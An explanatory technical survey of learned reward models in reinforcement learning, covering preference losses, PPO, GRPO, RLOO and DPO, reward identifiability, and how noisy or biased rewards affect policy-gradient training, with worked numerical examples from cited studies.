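# Learned reward models that supply the reward in reinforcement learning: training them, representing their output, and the effect of their errors on policy-gradient training

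## What a learned reward model is and where it enters training

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In a board game or a clean simulator, the rules determine the reward. Elsewhere, the reward may be noisy, corrupted or rare, or nobody may have managed to write a formula for it. The designer then trains a second neural network, called a learned reward model, to infer the reward. The model takes a situation and an action as input and estimates the reward the designer would have wanted to give. The training algorithm treats this estimate as the true reward.

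A robot learning to walk might be rewarded for its forward speed, which a sensor measures at every step. Each measurement is off by a random amount, so at a true speed of 2.0 metres per second the sensor may read 3.1 at one step and 1.4 at the next. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues imitated this in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by adding random noise to the rewards of simulated robots. They then trained a network whose predictions replaced the noisy rewards.

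No sensor measures the quality of a language model's answer, so the evidence comes from people. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. People prefer a response that drafts a polite apology with a new deadline to one that recommends saying they were busy and leaving it at that. A network trained on many such choices can score any prompt and response, and reinforcement learning then raises the probability of high-scoring responses.

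### States, actions and value

The same definitions apply to the robot and the language model. The *state* $s_t$ is the information the program has at step $t$: joint angles and velocities for the robot, the prompt plus the text so far for the language model. The *action* $a_t$ is what it does next, which is a set of motor torques for the robot and one more token (a word or a piece of one) for the language model. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the network being trained, with weights $\theta$, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. Each action is followed by a reward $r_t$ and a new state. The robot's reward arrives at every step. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement for a language model, in which the reward model's score arrives only with the token that ends the response.

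The *return* is the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The *value* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when all actions follow the current policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when the first action is $a$ and later actions follow the policy. The *advantage* $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in state $s$.

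Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so another network, the *critic*, estimates it. Waiting for the end of every episode to see the full return is slow, and the usual training target for the critic combines one reward with the critic's own estimate for the next state:

$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

This is the *temporal-difference target*. Subtracting the critic's estimate for the current state gives the temporal-difference error, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is also an estimate of the advantage. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the critic's estimates are 10 for the current state and 9.5 for the next, and the robot's true reward is 2.0. The target is then 2.0 + 8.55 = 10.55, and the estimated advantage is 0.55.

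### How rewards move the policy

Policy-gradient methods change $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected total reward $J$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write the gradient in a form that covers most of the family:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

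The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_t$ more probable. The weight $\Psi_t$ determines how far the update moves in that direction, or in the opposite direction if $\Psi_t$ is negative. Reward appears only in $\Psi_t$, which can be the return, the return minus a baseline, $Q$, the advantage or the temporal-difference error.

Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, derives the policy gradient for the one-step case. The expected reward is $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$. Its gradient is $\sum_a r(a) \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)$, and because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, this equals the average of $r(a) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$ over actions drawn from the policy. The algorithm can estimate this average from samples without differentiating the reward. The reward function can therefore be a black box, and a designer can replace it with a learned network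 without changing the rest of the algorithm.

Subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to one and so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero. It does change the variance of the gradient estimates. Cho shows that using the expected reward in the state as the baseline minimises an upper bound on this variance. The reward minus this baseline is the advantage.

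Three algorithms recur in the literature on reward models, and they differ mainly in how they get from rewards to advantages.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), which combines rewards with a critic's values to get advantages, then takes several gradient steps on the same batch of experience. PPO clips its objective to remove the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its old level. On seven simulated robot tasks, the method averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

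**RLOO** (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the mean reward of the others, so it does not need a critic.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), which also samples a group of responses to each question, 64 in that paper. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and assigns the result to every token of the response. It keeps PPO's clipped update.

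If four responses to the same prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 6, RLOO gives them advantages of about −2.7, −1.3, 0 and 4, and GRPO gives −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Both methods use only the differences between the scores. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that a GRPO group in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, has zero advantage and contributes no gradient from the reward. GRPO does not need a learned reward model. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a verifier compares the final answer with the reference and returns 1 or 0. Learned reward models matter where no such verifier exists or where the verifier makes mistakes.

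### Three rewards, two networks

The *true reward* $r$ expresses what the designer wants, such as the robot's actual speed or the actual quality of the answer. The *observed reward* $\tilde r$ is the signal the learner receives, such as a sensor reading. With human choices, the evidence is a record of which response somebody preferred rather than a number. The *inferred reward* $\hat r$ is the reward model's output. As Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) state in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, the goal is still the policy with the highest return in $r$, but the learner receives only $\tilde r$.

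Chen and colleagues call their reward model a "reward critic", which is easy to confuse with the usual critic, the value function. The reward model estimates the reward for one step or one response, while the critic estimates the sum of all future rewards under the current policy. The correct value for the critic therefore changes whenever the policy changes, even if the reward function stays fixed. The critic also bootstraps, meaning that it is trained partly on its own estimates, because its training target includes $V(s_{t+1})$. Fitting a network to observed rewards is easier in both respects. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes it as a regression problem with no bootstrapping and no moving targets.

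If an episode lasts a single step, the return is the reward, so a network that predicts reward from state and action also estimates $Q$, as Cho explains. This applies to a language model when its whole response counts as one action. Even so, PPO for language models usually keeps separate networks. Ahmadian and colleagues count up to four in memory at once: the policy, a frozen reference copy, the critic and the reward model. RLOO and GRPO do not use a critic.

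The reward model also needs its own loss, based on outside evidence, and should not learn from the policy's objective. *POPCORN* (2020), a paper on learning from partially observed data, explains that if the optimiser could adjust the reward function to increase the policy's estimated value, it would simply make all the rewards large. The policy would then perform terribly in practice despite its high estimated value.

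### The training loop

Chen and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots give a typical loop, with PPO as the underlying algorithm.

1. The current policy acts for 4,000 steps, and the program stores each state, action, next state and observed reward $\tilde r$.
2. The reward model trains for 40 iterations, using those observed rewards as its evidence.
3. The updated reward model goes back over the batch, and its inferred reward $\hat r$ takes the place of each $\tilde r$.
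4. The algorithm computes advantages from the inferred rewards and the critic's values.
5. The policy and the critic take their own gradient steps, and the next batch begins with the new policy.

Five hundred rounds make two million steps. The extra network adds little time at this scale. A run took 26 minutes with plain PPO and 30 minutes with a single reward model added.

With language models, step 2 usually happens once, before reinforcement learning starts, and step 3 has nothing to replace, since no person judges the fresh responses. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version that retrains the reward model as the policy moves. Another difference is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Ahmadian and colleagues' notation, adapted here, the policy trains on

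$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen reference copy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Without it, they write, optimising the reward model's score makes the text less coherent.

Inside steps 4 and 5 the inferred reward can enter at three places.

| Place | Quantity with the inferred reward | Where reward errors come in |
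|---|---|---|
| Return | $\hat r_t + \gamma \hat r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 \hat r_{t+2} + \dots$ | Every later step contributes its error |
| Value target | $\hat r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ | The critic absorbs the error and passes it on |
| Advantage | $\hat r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ | One error directly, the rest through the critic |

PPO implementations commonly blend the first and third using generalised advantage estimation (Schulman et al., 2015), which computes $\hat A_t = \sum_l (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Only the current temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ remains at $\lambda = 0$, while the sum equals the full return minus $V(s_t)$ at $\lambda = 1$.

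A designer can substitute the learned reward $\hat r$ at some of these places and keep the raw reward $\tilde r$ at others. Romoff and colleagues define their method by substituting it in the value target, while Chen and colleagues use inferred rewards throughout the algorithm. Even with partial substitution, a critic trained on $\hat r$ supplies the values in every advantage, so the reward model's errors still affect advantages computed with $\tilde r$.

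An error in the reward can cause a proportionally larger error in the advantage. In the earlier example, the true reward was 2.0 and the advantage was 0.55. If the sensor reads 3.1, the advantage becomes 1.65, three times the correct value. If the reward model outputs 2.2, the advantage becomes 0.75. The reward is then off by 10% and the advantage by 36%, because the advantage is a small difference between two larger numbers.

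### Bias, variance and two kinds of reward error

An estimate of the gradient can go wrong in two ways. Its *variance* is its scatter from one batch to the next. Its *bias* is the gap between its long-run average and the true gradient. Suppose the true slope along one weight is 2, and two methods each produce four estimates:

- Method A: −3, 7, 0, 4 (average 2, wide scatter)
- Method B: 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 (average 3, hardly any scatter)

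If these averages hold in the long run, A has high variance but no bias, and more data will bring its average arbitrarily close to 2. B looks far more trustworthy, but its average will settle on 3. In the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because, even with unlimited samples, a biased algorithm may fail to converge, or may converge to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

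How much bias to accept in exchange for lower variance depends on the setting. The parameter $\lambda$ controls this tradeoff. With a low value, the estimate relies more on an imperfect critic, which adds bias; with a high value, it relies more on a long sum of rewards, which adds variance. Robot learning has traditionally accepted some bias to reduce variance. But in the language-model runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, training reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ was lowered from 1. They attribute this to starting from a pretrained model, which already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the gradient has fairly low variance to begin with.

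Reward errors divide similarly into redrawn noise and persistent error. *Redrawn noise* is drawn afresh at each visit, like the jitter in the speed sensor. If its mean is zero, it averages out, though it adds variance and slows learning. *Persistent error* is the same whenever the same input recurs. A sensor that always reads high on gravel has persistent error, and so does a reward model that gives long answers too much credit, because the model is a fixed function between updates and returns the same score for the same response. Persistent error does not average out with repetition and can bias the gradient. Much real noise is a mixture of the two. When redrawn noise has a non-zero mean, the mean behaves as persistent error and only the remainder averages out.

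Fitting a reward model replaces independent noise in the reward readings with a persistent error. If the network in effect averages 25 readings of the same state and action, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to a typical error of 0.2. But that error is now stored in the network's weights, so it recurs unchanged on every visit until the next refit. This exchange is often very useful, but less so where the readings were already nearly clean or where the network has to extrapolate to states for which it has little data.

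The designer of such a network must first choose its training data, because noisy readings and human choices carry different information about $r$ and contain different mistakes. The designer must then choose the form of the output, which may be a single number or a probability for each of several reward levels. The network will still make some errors after both choices, and the last question, usually the hardest, is whether those errors will only slow the policy's learning or train it towards the wrong behaviour.

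## Choosing the evidence the reward is inferred from

The evidence used to infer a reward may be a number at every step, as from a speed sensor, or only a person's choice between two answers. Each kind of evidence needs its own training loss, and several reward functions may fit the same evidence equally well. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough evidence of a given kind would narrow it down to one value. Most of the evidence available to designers only partly identifies the true reward, and the choice among the reward functions that still fit sometimes changes what the policy learns.

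### Observed rewards at every step

If the learner receives an observed reward $\tilde r_t$ at each step, the usual loss is the squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde r_t - \hat r(s_t,a_t))^2\big].$$

The prediction that minimises this loss is the average of the reward readings for that state and action. If the readings are 3.1, 1.4 and 1.5, the best prediction is 2.0. Unlike comparisons, numerical readings give the reward a zero point and a scale.

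However, they identify the mean of $\tilde r$, which may differ from $r$. In one set of experiments, Romoff and colleagues replaced each reward with zero with probability $\epsilon$, which makes the mean observed reward $(1-\epsilon)r$. At $\epsilon = 0.6$, a perfect fit outputs 40% of the true reward everywhere. This doesn't change the ranking of policies, because every reward shrinks by the same factor. The sensor that reads high on gravel causes a worse error, because the network learns the gravel bonus as part of the reward, and removing it requires separate knowledge of the noise.

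Romoff and colleagues found that a badly initialised reward network occasionally made a run diverge. They therefore began training with a mix of inferred and observed rewards and phased out the observed rewards over the first 100 of about 500 updates.

### Pairwise preferences

People can often recognise a good backflip more easily than they can define one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The person picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model then had to predict the choice from the sum of its per-step rewards over each clip:

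$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, and chess rating systems convert rating differences into winning chances in much the same way. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours in total per task. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

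Reward models for language models still use this loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the common design. A language model reads the prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and a linear layer turns its final internal representation into one number. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big).$$

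The sum over steps has gone, because the whole response counts as one action.

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B to one prompt, and 75 choose A. Let $\Delta$ be the gap $\hat r(A) - \hat r(B)$. The average loss is $-0.75 \ln \sigma(\Delta) - 0.25 \ln \sigma(-\Delta)$:

- With $\Delta = 0$, the model predicts an even split and the loss is 0.693.
- With $\Delta = 3$, it predicts 95% for A and the loss is 0.799.
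- With $\Delta = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, it predicts 75% and the loss reaches its minimum, 0.562.

The gap of 1.10 comes entirely from the disagreement among the 100 people. If all of them had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as $\Delta$ grew, and only regularisation or the end of training would stop $\Delta$ from growing. A unanimous choice therefore pushes the scores apart equally hard whether people were rejecting a spelling mistake or a dangerous medical dose.

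The gap also depends on the assumed model of human choice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the loss as based on a preference model that generates people's choices from a hidden true reward. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, a 75% vote for A implies $\sigma(\Delta) = (0.75 - 0.05)/0.9 \approx 0.78$, and the gap becomes 1.25.

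### The missing zero point

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt identify the reward only up to a constant per prompt, because adding any number $c(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$ leaves the loss unchanged. For example, scores of 101.10 and 100 fit the votes between two responses as well as scores of 1.10 and 0. This constant rarely matters for the policy gradient. It cancels in RLOO and GRPO, which use only score differences, and in PPO the critic can learn it as part of the prompt's value. It does matter when comparing scores across prompts, for example to find the prompts that a model answers worst, because the loss does not put those scores on a common scale.

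Christiano and colleagues used clips that started from different states, so the comparisons link the states and leave undetermined only a single constant added to the reward at every step of the task. Because of this, they normalised the inferred rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation. If episodes vary in length, however, the choice of constant can change which policy is best. Suppose one episode has 10 steps at −1 each and another has 50 steps at −0.5 each. Their totals are −10 and −25, so the short episode is better. Adding 1 to every step changes the totals to 0 and 25, so the long episode is better, although every comparison between clips of equal length stays the same.

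### Demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert at work, without scores or comparisons. It looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be close to optimal. The usual probabilistic version assumes that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward, and maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Computing that likelihood exactly requires a sum over all possible trajectories, which is infeasible in large problems.

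Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a classification task. A network $D$, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the current policy:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $f$ is a learned function and $s'$ is the next state. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to minimise the classification loss $-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\ln D] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-D)]$ and updating the policy using the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere.

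Even perfect demonstrations leave the reward open in a way that comparisons do not. Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues, which concerns rewards of the form

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The added part is a *shaping term*. Over an episode, the $+\Phi$ from one step cancels the $-\Phi$ from the next, so the optimal policy stays the same. An expert pursuing $r$ and an expert pursuing $\hat r$ therefore behave identically, and no number of demonstrations can separate the two rewards.

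The shaping term can reward the wrong actions when the environment changes. Suppose that turning left in the training maze leads towards the goal. A model that takes the state and action as inputs may learn a bonus for turning left, because turning left always led to a state with high $\Phi$. If someone then moves a wall so that turning left leads to a dead end, the model still gives the bonus.

Fu and colleagues addressed this by splitting $f$ into $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ is kept as the reward and $h$ absorbs the shaping. They proved that in deterministic environments, if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics meet a technical condition, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. Conversely, they proved that a learned reward that stays correct under every possible dynamics must depend on the state alone. In their transfer tests, state-only rewards still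 produced optimal or near-optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed, while methods that ignored shaping failed. The experts in these tests were policies trained on the hidden true reward, so they fit the assumption that experts behave near-optimally. The learned reward could encode a human expert's habitual mistakes as goals.

### Episode totals and partial labels

Sometimes the only evidence is a total for the whole episode, such as a final game score. *Return decomposition* splits that total into per-step rewards, for instance by minimising

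$$\Big(R_{\text{total}} - \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2.$$

One episode's total does not determine the reward for each step. If steps A and B together earn 5, any two numbers that sum to 5 will fit. With two more episodes, in which A and C earn 3 and B and C earn 4, the only solution is that A is worth 2, B is worth 3 and C is worth 1. If two steps always occur together, no number of episodes can determine their individual rewards. The totals also cannot determine shaping terms, which without discounting cancel from the total whenever $\Phi$ is zero at the start and end.

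Christiano and colleagues' reward model solves the related problem of learning per-step rewards from judgements of whole clips. They found comparisons of short clips much more useful than comparisons of single states, and nearly as quick for people to make. A trajectory's reward may also not be a sum of per-step rewards. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) allows it to be any function of the whole trajectory. An essay might need such a reward if, for example, its last paragraph contradicts its first.

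A designer may instead have exact labels for a few steps or responses and none for the rest. The simplest *semi-supervised* method fits $\hat r$ to the labelled part, with squared error or the preference loss, and then uses $\hat r$ to score the unlabelled part. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, this method supplied a reward at every step from feedback on under 1% of the agent's interactions. They trained several reward models and requested labels for the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way made performance worse.

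Labels from a reward model add coverage but no new information about $r$. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra coverage helps on a summarisation task, using a reward model to label responses to additional prompts. This nearly tripled the policy's training set but barely improved the policy's win rate.

### State, action and next state as inputs

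The reward model's inputs limit which rewards it can represent. A model $\hat r(s)$ gives every action in a state the same reward, $\hat r(s,a)$ can distinguish actions, and $\hat r(s,a,s')$ can also distinguish their outcomes. Romoff and colleagues compared all three on simulated robots. These are the average final returns over ten runs without added noise:

| Task | Plain PPO | $\hat r(s)$ | $\hat r(s,a)$ | $\hat r(s,a,s')$ |
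|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | 174 | 1,638 | 1,245 |
| Reacher | −6.5 | −99.9 | −6.5 | −7.1 |
| Hopper | 1,855 | 1,820 | 1,828 | 1,832 |
| Walker2d | 2,341 | 2,347 | 2,447 | 2,456 |

Some of these robot tasks penalise large motor torques. The torque is the action, so a model that receives only the state cannot distinguish small torques from large ones. At best, it can output the average penalty under the current policy, which shifts as the policy changes. In Hopper and Walker2d, the choice of input made little difference.

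For Atari games, Romoff and colleagues used a reward model that takes only the state, $\hat r(s)$. Points in these games usually arrive several steps after the action that earned them and depend mostly on what is on the screen, so including the action would only make the regression harder. Christiano and colleagues similarly gave their model the last four observations for Atari, but gave it both the observation and the action for robots.

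The torque penalty conflicts with Fu and colleagues' advice to make the reward depend only on the state. A state-only reward can still work after the dynamics change, but it cannot penalize actions. When the reward is learned from direct reward readings, shaping ambiguity is not a concern, and the model can safely take the action as an input. When it is inferred from demonstrations, a designer who needs an action penalty has to accept some risk that the reward will fail in a changed environment.

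### Training the policy without a reward model

For language models there is a popular way to skip the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) in 2023. It starts from the previous section's objective, the reward minus a drift penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy for that objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

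where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss then depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so gradient descent on the preference data trains the policy directly. In the 75-to-25 example, the policy must raise the odds of A over B, relative to the reference model, by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 3 when $\beta = 1$ and about 59,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

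The practical attraction is cost: as *PILAF* (2025) points out, DPO does without two of PPO's four networks, the reward model and the critic.

Zhang and Ying give further reasons to avoid reward inference. The assumed preference model may be wrong, the designer has no true reward to test against, the policy may move to inputs unlike the training data, and many reward functions can explain the same choices. They also object to DPO because its derivation requires that an action fully determine the next state. This holds for text, where the next state is the old text plus one token, but not for a robot in gusting wind.

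Their alternative estimates the policy gradient directly from people's choices:

1. Move the policy's parameters a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $v$.
2. Run the original and the altered policy $N$ times each, and pair up the trajectories.
3. Ask $M$ people about each pair, and record the share $p_n$ who prefer the altered policy's trajectory.
4. Convert each share into a reward gap, $\sigma^{-1}(p_n)$. A share of 75% again gives 1.10.
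5. Average the gaps, multiply by $v$ and by $d/\mu$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and step in that direction.

The method infers reward differences without building a reward function for the whole task, and it requires knowing the function $\sigma$ that links those differences to choices. Zhang and Ying tested it with simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid where 40% of moves went in the opposite direction. Their method reached an average return of 1.94, against 1.80 for a reward model with PPO and −4.13 for DPO. With margins of ±0.09, the lead over the reward model is slight. The lead grew when the simulated people followed a different choice model, with returns of 2.13 against 1.72, but in that test their method used the correct choice model while the reward model still assumed Bradley–Terry.

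Zhang and Ying's method used a million judgements per policy update, with 1,000 evaluators judging each of 1,000 pairs. Christiano and colleagues needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons for an entire task. Zhang and Ying's bound on the number of queries also grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters, so the method is far from practical for a large network unless the judgements can come from a much cheaper source than people.

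### Scoring new samples

The main argument for using a reward model instead of DPO is that it can score responses that no person has seen. Swamy and colleagues isolated this advantage by training a reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same preferences. They then sampled 25 new responses per prompt from the DPO policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO again on the top and bottom responses. This form of *online DPO* used no new human data and improved the policy more than a second pass of DPO over the original data did.

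The result is puzzling, because a reward model cannot contain more information than the preferences it learned from. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes should reach the same policy if both networks can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is exact. Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the reward model learns more easily from limited data than the policy does. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many samples almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

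Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which route wins when the networks have limited capacity but unlimited data:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Reward model first, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
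| No | No | Depends on the task |

Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with the middle two rows. With limited data, reward models should in theory do better than DPO if the reward depends on only a few features. In a constructed two-token task with $d$ features, $k$ of which matter, the reward model's error shrinks as $k \ln d / n$ for $n$ comparisons, while DPO's shrinks as $d/n$. For 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. Achieving this smaller error requires an estimator that exploits the sparsity, and standard reward-model training does not use one. Still, ordinary reward models ranked responses better than DPO when Shi and colleagues cut the training data to a few thousand comparisons.

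A DPO policy can itself serve as a reward model, with the log-ratio derived above as its reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that such implicit reward models consistently did worse than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues later attributed much of the gap to the implicit model's sensitivity to wording. They trained both kinds to prefer agreement over disagreement, using four hand-written responses of each type, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit model ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit model ranked about 2% correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Raising the probability of one wording takes probability away from its synonyms, so training had lowered the scores of paraphrases of the preferred responses.

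Razin and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that implicit models rank poorly because writing answers is harder than judging them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the explicit one, but produced no valid routes. This result weakens the case for explaining ranking accuracy with Swamy and colleagues' account of why online training produces better policies, but it does not refute that account.

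In Razin and colleagues' tests on six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit model on paraphrased and translated responses. But the implicit model did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, used a reward model to set target probabilities for a group of candidate responses and trained the policy to match them. The policy ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Both figures are close to chance and come from three runs with a 410-million-parameter model. DPO also had no reward model to learn from, so a fairer test would compare DDO-RM with PPO using the same reward model, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

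## Recovering the reward from noisy observed rewards

A reward model fitted to observed rewards learns their average, so it recovers the true reward only if the noise has a mean of zero. If the noise is biased, the designer has to correct the observed rewards, which requires some knowledge of how the noise turns one reward into another.

### Averaging zero-mean noise

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that independent zero-mean reward noise does not bias REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which weights each action by the return that followed it. The noise only adds variance, so a reward model can reduce the data needed for training, but the policy would eventually learn without it.

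Averaging $N$ independent readings of a reward divides the noise variance by $N$. If each reading $\tilde r$ has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of the readings has variance $N\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/N$.

The critic's training target contains the value of the next state as well as the reward, so its variance has three parts:

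$$\text{Var}[\tilde r + \gamma V(s')] = \text{Var}[\tilde r] + \text{Var}[\gamma V(s')] + 2\,\text{Cov}[\tilde r, \gamma V(s')].$$

Romoff and colleagues analysed the case in which the reward model is a table that stores a separate average for each transition. Replacing $\tilde r$ with an average of $N$ readings divides the first and last terms by $N$. The variance of the target therefore changes by

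$$-\Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Big(\text{Var}[\tilde r] + 2\,\text{Cov}[\tilde r, \gamma V(s')]\Big).$$

This reduces the variance whenever $\text{Var}[\tilde r] > -2\,\text{Cov}[\tilde r, \gamma V(s')]$. The covariance is zero if the reward depends only on the state and action, and Romoff and colleagues expect it to be positive in most other cases. The condition can fail if high rewards tend to come just before bad states, as they might for a robot that gains speed by lunging forward and then falls over. The middle term, $\text{Var}[\gamma V(s')]$, does not depend on how many readings are averaged.

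Romoff and colleagues tested this on a chain of five states. The agent always moved right, and in each state it received a fixed reward with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. They tried rewards of 1, 2 and 5 and trained a value function for 100 episodes. Averaged rewards gave more accurate values, including at high learning rates, where a single noisy target distorts the estimates most.

When people supply the rewards, a designer can also pay several of them to judge the same behaviour. *On Training in Imagination* compares this with spending the money on more rollouts, which are complete runs of the policy. Suppose the gradient from one rollout has variance $V_0$ without reward noise, and one annotator's noise adds $k$. With $m$ annotators per rollout, the variance per rollout is $V_0 + k/m$, but a budget of $B$ judgements covers only $B/m$ rollouts. The gradient averaged over those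 rollouts has variance $(mV_0 + k)/B$, which grows with $m$. So if rollouts cost nothing, it is better to use one annotator per rollout and collect more rollouts. Averaging annotators can be worthwhile when rollouts are expensive, and so can a more careful annotation process that reduces noise faster than it raises the price.

### Gains in simulated robots and Atari games

Romoff and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network and trained policies on four simulated robots for a million steps each, with ten runs per setting. One kind of noise added a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each reward. Another replaced the reward, with probability $\epsilon$, by a random number between −1 and 1. They compared the reward model with the better of two baselines: plain PPO, and PPO with a value network that also learned to predict the reward. These are the average gains:

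| Noise level ($\sigma$ or $\epsilon$) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −7.63% | 29.21% | 74.25% | 89.55% | 175.59% |
| Uniform replacement | −7.63% | 84.05% | 98.39% | 183.70% | 557.40% |

The largest figure is high largely because of how gains were measured. Each gain is the improvement over the better baseline, divided by the gap between that baseline's score and a random policy's. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the baseline scored −305 with 40% replacement and a random policy scored −272, so the divisor was only 33 points. The reward model's score of 368 therefore counts as a gain of 2,044%. The average gain for the other three robots was 62%, which is still substantial.

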